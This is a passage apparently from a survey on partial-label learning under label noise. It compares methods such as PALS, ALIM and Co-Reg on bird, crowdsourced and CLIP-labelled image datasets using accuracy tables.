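Human annotators confuse classes that look alike, and some benchmarks imitate this. In CIFAR-100H, the harder version of CIFAR-100 described earlier, the wrong candidates come from related classes. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, so every wrong candidate is another bird species. The table gives the accuracies that Xu and colleagues and Saravanan and colleagues report at η = 0.2.

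| Method | CIFAR-100H, *q* = 0.5 | CUB-200, *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| RC | 48.03 | 44.74 |
| CR-DPLL | 53.72 | 44.19 |
| PiCO | 59.81 | 53.05 |
| PiCO+ | 68.31 | 60.65 |
| ALIM-Onehot | 72.36 | 63.91 |
| ALIM-Scale | 73.42 | 68.38 |
| PALS | 75.16 | 75.76 |

The order of the last four methods is the same as on CIFAR-100 with mixup. ALIM-Scale beats ALIM-Onehot on both datasets, which fits the earlier finding that committing to one label is risky when the network's top prediction is often wrong.

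PALS has its largest lead on CUB-200, but only part of it comes from resistance to noise. At η = 0.2, PALS leads ALIM-Scale by 7.4 points. With clean candidate sets at the same partial rate, it already leads by about 5 points (79.46% to 74.26%). Noise lowers the accuracy of PALS by 3.7 points, ALIM-Scale by 5.9 and PiCO by 19.1.

Peng used different rates, *q* = 0.03 and η = 0.3, and got much lower scores on CUB-200. PaPi alone reached 43.56%. Adding ALIM-Scale raised that to 51.44%, and adding Peng's method instead raised it to 52.78%. The lead of just 1.3 points is close to the 1.1-point gap between the same two combinations on CIFAR-100 at *q* = 0.05 and the same noise rate.

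### Crowdsourced photographs

Saravanan and colleagues also tested PALS on three image collections with several human annotations per image: Treeversity (plants), Benthic (seafloor life), and Plankton (underwater images of plankton). They compared PALS with DivideMix and ELR+, two methods for single noisy labels, and started every method from the same pretrained ResNet-50.

| Annotators | Method | Treeversity | Benthic | Plankton |
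|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | DivideMix | 77.84 | 71.72 | 91.79 |
| Ten | ELR+ | 79.05 | 67.53 | 91.76 |
| Ten | PiCO | 84.74 | 51.01 | 24.95 |
| Ten | PALS | 81.56 | 77.50 | 90.04 |
| Three | DivideMix | 76.38 | 71.50 | 91.96 |
| Three | ELR+ | 77.07 | 69.35 | 91.36 |
| Three | ALIM-Onehot | 82.58 | 49.17 | 23.75 |
| Three | PALS | 80.47 | 76.52 | 90.20 |

PiCO performs best on Treeversity but badly on Benthic and very badly on Plankton. ALIM, which Xu and colleagues combine with PiCO by default, also performs badly on Benthic and Plankton, so its failure may come from PiCO rather than from ALIM's way of reweighting labels. Candidate sets that omit the true label can't explain PiCO's poor results, because Saravanan and colleagues describe the noise rate with ten annotators as negligible.

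Peng's results support that reading. Adding ALIM-Onehot to PaPi raised accuracy from 80.90% to 82.24% on Benthic and by about 3.5 points on two versions of Treeversity. Peng built the candidate sets differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they show that ALIM can work on seafloor images.

Part of PALS's advantage may come from extra information. In this experiment, it weighted neighbours' votes by how often annotators had chosen each label. A plain candidate set doesn't record these frequencies. If nine annotators choose one label and the tenth chooses another, the set contains both labels with nothing to show that the first is far more likely to be correct.

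On Plankton, even PALS trails the two single-label methods by one to two points. Candidate sets don't always beat one label per image, so testing both makes sense when each image has several annotations.

### Candidate sets written by a model

In *Bridging Weakly-Supervised Learning and VLM Distillation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models, which connect images with text, instead of human annotators to label six image collections. They gave one of these models, CLIP, the class names in several differently worded phrases. Each wording produced one predicted class for each image, and the image's candidate set contained every class predicted at least once.

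The resulting noise rate, the share of candidate sets that omit the true label, varies widely. With a small version of CLIP, it is 5% on CIFAR-10, 22% on CIFAR-100 and 62% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, has a much lower rate than CLIP on SVHN (17%) but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (40%).

These errors also follow patterns, which undermines the many methods that rely on networks fitting wrong labels late. If CLIP mistook every blurred 7 for a 1, for example, the network could learn that mistake as easily as a correct rule. The mislabelled images would have low losses from early in training, and their neighbours would have the same wrong label.

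Wang and colleagues designed Co-Reg for this situation. During warm-up, its loss is $-\log P$ minus the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability. With ten classes and two candidates, this loss is lowest when the candidates together get about 58% of the probability and the other eight classes get 42%. PRODEN would push the probability of those eight classes towards zero.

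Co-Reg trains two networks. Each network flags images whose best candidate label has a high loss, and the other network uses that split between flagged and unflagged images. Co-Reg replaces the candidate sets of flagged images with targets from the two networks' combined predictions. It also uses mixup, contrastive training and class prototypes.

The table gives test accuracy with the small version of CLIP as the annotator. Fashion-MNIST contains clothing pictures, EuroSAT satellite images and GTSRB German traffic signs. CLIP alone and DivideMix use CLIP's average prediction over the different wordings.

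| Dataset | Sets with the true label | CLIP alone | DivideMix | CR-DPLL | ALIM-Scale | Co-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.21 | 89.01 | 93.83 | 84.20 | 93.59 | 94.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.50 | 62.74 | 66.03 | 60.05 | 64.61 | 71.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.65 | 65.14 | 74.21 | 71.27 | 72.36 | 76.28 |
| EuroSAT | 67.11 | 30.78 | 37.74 | 8.85 | 37.11 | 65.54 |
| GTSRB | 41.78 | 25.57 | 32.69 | 27.16 | 31.81 | 41.18 |
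| SVHN | 38.39 | 8.82 | 17.16 | 6.82 | 20.66 | 46.57 |

All the methods that allow for wrong labels improve on CLIP itself. CR-DPLL, which assumes that each candidate set contains the true label, falls below CLIP on four of the six datasets. On EuroSAT it does slightly worse than random guessing among the ten classes.

ALIM gains surprisingly little from the candidate sets. DivideMix trains on only one label per image, yet it beats ALIM-Scale on every dataset except SVHN. On CIFAR-100 with candidate sets from LLaVA, the network trained with ALIM-Scale reached 43.83% accuracy, below LLaVA's own 50.87%. ALIM repairs a candidate set when the network scores a label outside the set higher than those in it, which rarely happens once the network has learned the annotator's labeling patterns.

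Co-Reg is the most accurate method on every dataset tested, narrowly on CIFAR-10 and by 26 points or more on EuroSAT and SVHN. On SVHN, its accuracy is higher than the proportion of candidate sets that contain the true digit, so it must have corrected many of CLIP's mistakes. It combines so many techniques that we can't tell from the comparison which matters most, but Wang and colleagues report that training on the flagged images is crucial. This is also what distinguishes Co-Reg from a method that discards them. They didn't test PALS or Peng's method, which both rely on neighbours and so could be weaker when similar images share the same wrong label.

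A few correct labels help more than any of these training methods. With 16 correctly labelled images per class, Co-Reg's accuracy rose from 46.57% to 80.67% on SVHN and from 65.54% to 91.98% on EuroSAT. Each dataset has ten classes, so this takes 160 images, far fewer than the thousands of validation images in the CIFAR experiments. With one image per class, accuracy on SVHN fell to 29.66%.

### Training the pretrained model itself

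In the experiments described earlier, He and colleagues adjusted CLIP to the candidate sets instead of using it as an annotator. Starting from CLIP made averaged MAE usable with 100 classes. *NLPrompt* (2024) found a similar benefit for single noisy labels when it used MAE for prompt learning, which adjusts the text given to the model instead of its weights. It reports strong resistance to wrong labels and high accuracy. Bounded losses therefore look like a promising defence for pretrained models, although neither paper tested them on candidate sets that omit the true label. Research on prompt learning with candidate sets continues, for example in *Holistic Optimal Label Selection for Robust Prompt Learning under Partial Labels* (2026).

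He and colleagues warn that their approach depends heavily on the quality of the pretrained model, which may miss fine distinctions between classes. Human annotators also find these distinctions hard. For example, if CLIP can't tell a malamute from a husky, it offers little help with a photograph whose annotator couldn't tell them apart either.
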